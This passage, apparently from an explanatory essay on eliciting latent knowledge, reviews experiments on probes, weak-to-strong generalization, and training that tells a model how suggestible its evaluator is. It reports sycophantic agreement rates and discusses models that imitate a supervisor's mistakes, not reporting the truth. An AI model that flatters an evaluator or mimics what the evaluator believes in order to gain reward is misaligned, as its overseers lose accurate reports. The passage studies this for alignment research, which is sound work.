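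Even a perfectly accurate probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. When Jayabahu pushed the Gemma model's activations in the direction that the better probe had found, at most 2 in 1,000 of the answers tested became truthful. Ying and colleagues found something similar in Llama. Shifting its activations along directions specific to one kind of truth usually made it favour correct answers slightly more, but shifting them along the general direction, which worked for every kind, made it favour correct answers less. Most probe experiments establish only the correlation in ARC's checklist, not the causal role.

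### Supervisors who make mistakes

In the experiments above, the labels used for training were correct. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied training when some of the labels are wrong. They trained small language models on a task, had them label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels. The true label corresponds to the diamond, and the small model's label to the verdict. If the strong model only copied the small model, it would recover none of the gap between the small model's performance and that of a strong model trained on true labels.

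On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2. It recovered nearly 80 percent when the researchers added a term to the loss that rewarded confident predictions. Results were much worse for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. A perfect imitator would have fitted the training labels better than an honest student, yet training did not produce one. ARC argues that wrong labels favour the simulator because they give it a lower loss than the honest reporter. In these experiments, other influences offset part of that advantage.

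The likely reason is that GPT-4 already understood the tasks well but may have had no ready-made representation of a small model's mistakes, which made them hard to imitate. The experiment therefore lacks the representation of the supervisor that makes a human simulator simple to build, and this is the main weakness of the comparison. Future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, and Burns and colleagues warn that copying human supervisors may then be much easier. The amount of training also matters. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, concludes that a strong model trained for too long overfits its weak supervisor's labels.

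*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* tries to make use of the supervisor's faults by describing them to the model. In its arithmetic experiment, a user proposes an answer to a one-digit sum and the model says whether it is correct. The sum's real answer stands for the diamond, and an evaluator who likes agreement stands for the human judge. If the user is wrong, the model gets a reward of 1 for saying so and s for agreeing, where s measures how suggestible the evaluator is. In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. At test time, the prompt described an evaluator who could not be swayed at all.

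Models trained with the descriptions wrongly agreed an average of 21.6 percent of the time, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained on the same rewards without them. With randomly shuffled descriptions the rate was 47.6 percent, so the extra text alone did not help. Six of the nine training runs produced models that responded to the description, while the other three kept the original model's tendency to agree.

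This is evidence that a model can respond sensibly to an evaluator stricter than any in its training. But whenever s was below 1, honesty already earned more reward than agreement, so the strictest evaluators in training rewarded the right answer to every question. The model could therefore succeed by continuing to give right answers at a slightly stricter setting, without having to report a fact that every evaluator in training had missed.

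In the paper's other experiment, a Llama model was trained on political articles with four known slants, each labelled, and then asked for unbiased articles. An AI grader judged 64.8 percent of its responses even-handed, compared with 49.8 percent after the same training without labels. The original model had scored 82.0 percent, although it refused to answer more often. The labels prevented a little under half of the drop caused by training on slanted articles. The grader came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the articles, which may have influenced the scores.

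The arithmetic experiment is also the better guide to ELK because even-handedness is more a matter of style than a fact the model could know and conceal. A test closer to ELK would use evaluators who differ in how much they can see but are all fooled by some tampering, and then ask the model to answer for an evaluator who is never fooled. Neither experiment would have revealed the slightly better simulated evaluator that ARC warned about.
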